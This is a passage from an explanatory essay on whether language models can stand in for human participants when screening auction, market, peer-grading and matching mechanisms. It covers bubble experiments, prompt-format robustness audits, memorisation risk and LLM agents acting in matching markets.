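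The human experiment will expose a bad mechanism that did well in simulation, but a good mechanism that did poorly will never be tested on people, so that mistake will go unnoticed. A designer who had used only Gemini would have rejected the clock description. It is therefore safer to use the models to choose which mechanisms to test first than to choose which to abandon.

People and GPT-4o produce matching rankings of auctions by how far bids depart from theory, but a seller may care more about revenue. Suppose the second-highest value is $30, so the seller gets $30 if everyone bids truthfully. If people bid 10% too high in a sealed auction, the seller gets $33, compared with about $30 in a clock auction, where people's errors are small and fall on both sides. If GPT-4o bids 10% too low in the sealed auction, the seller gets $27, compared with $30 in the clock auction. Both bid closer to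 theory in the clock auction, but the seller would earn more from people in the sealed auction and more from GPT-4o in the clock auction. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn against using the models to predict revenue.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence of how people behave than it seems. In the second-price auctions with related values, all five models mostly bid too low, while people mostly bid too high, so a designer who relied on the models' agreement would have expected the opposite error.

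The main obstacle to using language models to evaluate peer grading is that there are few human rankings of payment rules to compare a model's with. The Halloween game and the trial at EPFL also suggest different conclusions about flat fees. A model that ranks auctions as people do may not rank these payment rules as students would.

The proposal may also become outdated quickly. The three models that matched the human ranking came out between August 2024 and February 2025. GPT-5-mini, the newer reasoning model, bid almost perfectly in private-value auctions and so gave no useful ranking. If later models resemble it, their better bidding will make them worse substitutes for human participants.

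### Markets without bubbles

Financial experiments give a more discouraging result. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) notes that earlier studies had not compared the market dynamics of language-model agents with those of people. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison using an experiment known for producing bubbles. Traders could hold cash, which earned 5% interest per period, or shares, which paid a dividend of 0.40 or 1.00 with equal probability. After 30 periods, the experimenters bought back each share for 14. A share was worth 14 throughout, because 14 in cash earns 0.70 per period, the same as the average dividend.

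In 19 markets with human traders, prices formed large bubbles, and the average price typically differed from the true value of 14 by about 21. In markets with 20 copies of one language model, the typical difference ranged from 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.1 for GPT-3.5. Henning and colleagues class three of the six models as closest to the human pattern because their prices rose above the true value, but even those bubbles were small. The models' trading strategies also varied less than people's did. Henning and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use markets of language models to imitate human markets or to pilot experiments with people.

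This contradicts the screening proposal less than it appears to, because Henning and colleagues compared levels, which did not match in the auctions either. They also tested only one market design, so they had no ranking of designs to check. But their result does show that a designer who wanted a rule to prevent bubbles would learn nothing from screening with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, because those models produced hardly any bubbles.

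A ranking can also depend on the model. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) had four artificial buyers and four artificial sellers trade under five sets of rules. The buyers' values were 100, 90, 70 and 50, and the sellers' costs were 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best outcome is three trades with a total gain of (100 − 30) + (90 − 45) + (70 − 65) = 120 per period. The table shows what percentage of this gain the traders achieved.

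| Rules | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market: sealed offers, matched centrally | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Continuous double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Sellers post prices | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Buyers post prices | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| Bargaining in random pairs | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |

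The first three models rank the rules similarly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.6 to 0.8 between any two. Gemini's ranking is unrelated to theirs, with a tau of 0 or −0.2. It puts bargaining second and the continuous double auction last. The average column therefore does not describe any single model well.

Screening with all four models would support a trial of the call market, which came first or second for every model. It would not justify dropping the continuous double auction, in which Gode and Sunder's random traders came close to full efficiency. Chupilkin let each trader act only once per period in the double auction, which may partly explain its low figures. Chupilkin collected no human data, so the experiment cannot show which model's ranking is closest to people's.

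### Robustness audits and memorised experiments

Researchers test many language-model simulations much less rigorously than this. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies and found that 15 relied entirely on subjective judgements, such as whether the behaviour looked believable. Some used another language model as the judge. The paper sets a minimum standard: researchers should test the behaviour the simulation is meant to explain, compare it with human data, and repeat the simulation. The auction study does well on the first two requirements, as far as its reconstructed human data allow.

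A simulation's result can depend on how the prompt is formatted, and repeating the simulation with the same prompt does not reveal this. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They described every agent as strategic and wanting the highest payoff. With GPT-5.2, agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when this description was a bulleted list than when it was a paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. Changing how the agents saw the history of the game had little effect.

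This is a particular problem for comparing mechanisms, because two mechanisms always need different descriptions. Output agreement takes one sentence to explain, while Φ-divergence pairing takes a page. If agents grade differently under the two rules, the cause could be the incentives or the length and layout of the text. The researcher can write several descriptions of each rule and check whether the mechanisms rank the same way under all of them.

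Ye and colleagues call such checks robustness audits and argue that stronger claims need stricter audits. A simulation that only suggests a hypothesis needs a modest audit, while one that evaluates a policy needs the most demanding. They distinguish changes that should affect the result, such as who interacts with whom, from changes that should not, such as the use of bullet points. If a result depends on the first kind, the researcher should limit the claim to the conditions where it holds. If it depends on the second kind, it may be an artifact of how the simulation was programmed. Critics say that full audits require too many resources, but Ye and colleagues reply that researchers can concentrate on the choices most likely to affect their claim.

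In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) set similar conditions for exploratory work. A pattern should persist when the random seed, prompt wording or model changes, and it should be possible to disprove it with data. For research into causes, they accept language models only as limited parts of a conventional agent-based model.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of this kind to study the tests that rate AI systems. Language models make decisions for AI companies, funders and a regulator, while fixed rules handle the consumers and the scoring. The program hides each system's true abilities from all the agents, so the researchers can compare test scores with what users get. They can also replace the language models with simple written rules to see which results depend on the language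 models. In the simulation, keeping test questions private narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few. The researchers present this finding as a hypothesis.

The same division of labour would suit peer grading. Ordinary code could draw the true scores and produce each grader's signal from a chosen λ, and the language model would decide only what to report. The researcher would still set effort as a number, so the experiment would test only strategy.

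None of these checks detects whether a model has memorised the experiment. Larooij and Törnberg warn that models are trained on the scientific literature, so an apparent discovery may be a published result that the model is repeating. Shah and colleagues do not list this risk among their limitations, although last-minute bidding on eBay is a well-known example in economics. Their second-price results count against simple recall, because a model repeating the literature would have bid too high, and most bid too low. But a model might still have picked up the general lesson that clock auctions are easier. A better test would use a human experiment conducted after the model's training ended, or change the payoffs so that the published result is no longer the right answer.

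### When the participants are AI agents

The simulations described so far use language models in place of people. In some markets, people may hand their decisions to AI agents, and a simulation can then use the same agents that will take part in the market. It no longer matters whether they behave like people. For example, GPT-5-mini stated the best strategy for the clock auctions but never completed the step-by-step procedure, so it left no bids. A study of human bidding would treat this as missing data, but an auction house that expects AI bidders would need to fix the problem before opening.

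Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino tested this second use in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026). Their agents acted for job seekers and companies, students and schools, or parents and nurseries, with five on each side. The agents negotiated freely in some markets and submitted rankings to one of five mechanisms in others. The researchers ran 100 trials of each combination of market, setting and preferences. Every agent knew all the others' preferences, which made it as easy as possible to find a lie that would improve its match.

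The mechanisms generally produced more stable and efficient matches than free negotiation did. The agents were also much more honest than people. In deferred acceptance, one side applies in order of preference and the other side provisionally holds its best applicants. Lying never helps an applicant under this mechanism, yet only 45% to 55% of people told the truth in a comparable experiment. A variant, efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, removes applications that displace somebody else without helping the applicant. Under the variant, 65% to 70% of people were honest, even though lying can sometimes help. Hoshino and colleagues had predicted that AI agents would exploit this chance to gain by lying and be less honest than people, but the agents were more honest.

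Theory did not fully predict when the agents would be honest. Top trading cycles is another mechanism in which lying never helps an applicant, but the agents were not always more truthful under it than under the efficiency-adjusted variant, where lying can help.

An agent's honesty may help the market but hurt the agent's owner. If an agent tells the truth when a lie would have won a place at a better school, it has served the family poorly, and the family may switch to a more strategic agent. The honesty was observed in particular models with particular prompts, and either can change quickly. Designers would need to repeat the tests with each new model version and with the instructions that owners actually write.

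They would also need to mix models. When Henning and colleagues put all six of their models in the same market, prices stayed near the true value in two runs and formed a noticeable bubble in the third.

Too little variety in a model's answers causes a different problem. If two students use the same model to grade and its answers barely vary, they will agree nearly every time. Output agreement would then pay them more than it pays careful graders, even if the model misjudged the essay, just as it would overpay students who all count typing errors.

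Proofs are more valuable because future versions of a model may behave differently from those tested. A more capable agent might find ways to gain by lying in the efficiency-adjusted variant that the tested agents missed or declined to use. In ordinary deferred acceptance, applicants cannot gain by lying, however capable the agent.
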